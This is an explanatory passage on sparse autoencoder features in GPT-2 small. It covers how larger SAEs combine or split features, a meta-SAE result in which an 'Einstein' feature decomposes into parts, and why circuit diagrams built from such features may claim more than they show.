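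To test whether an SAE's features are complete, researchers trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented and made its reconstruction worse unless they replaced the existing features. Others improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed.

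A larger SAE can combine features that a smaller one keeps separate, as well as add new ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. Training penalises active features, so it favours the combined feature even though that feature isn't more basic. A circuit built with the small SAE could contain "blue" and "square" as separate nodes, while a circuit built with the larger one would contain a single "blue square" node for the same activation.

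Leask and colleagues found such combinations in practice by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs therefore don't seem to converge on atomic units, and the number of features remains the researcher's choice.

The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist, but they suggest that SAEs may still be useful and that researchers can try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. On this view, a head could be the right unit for explaining how a model copies any name, while neurons or features could be the right units for changing one ability with less damage to others.

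This is a reasonable way to choose a tool, but it supports a weaker claim than many circuit diagrams seem to make. An "Einstein" node can be useful for predicting an answer even if the model doesn't treat Einstein as a single thing. The same caution applies to a head with a useful name.
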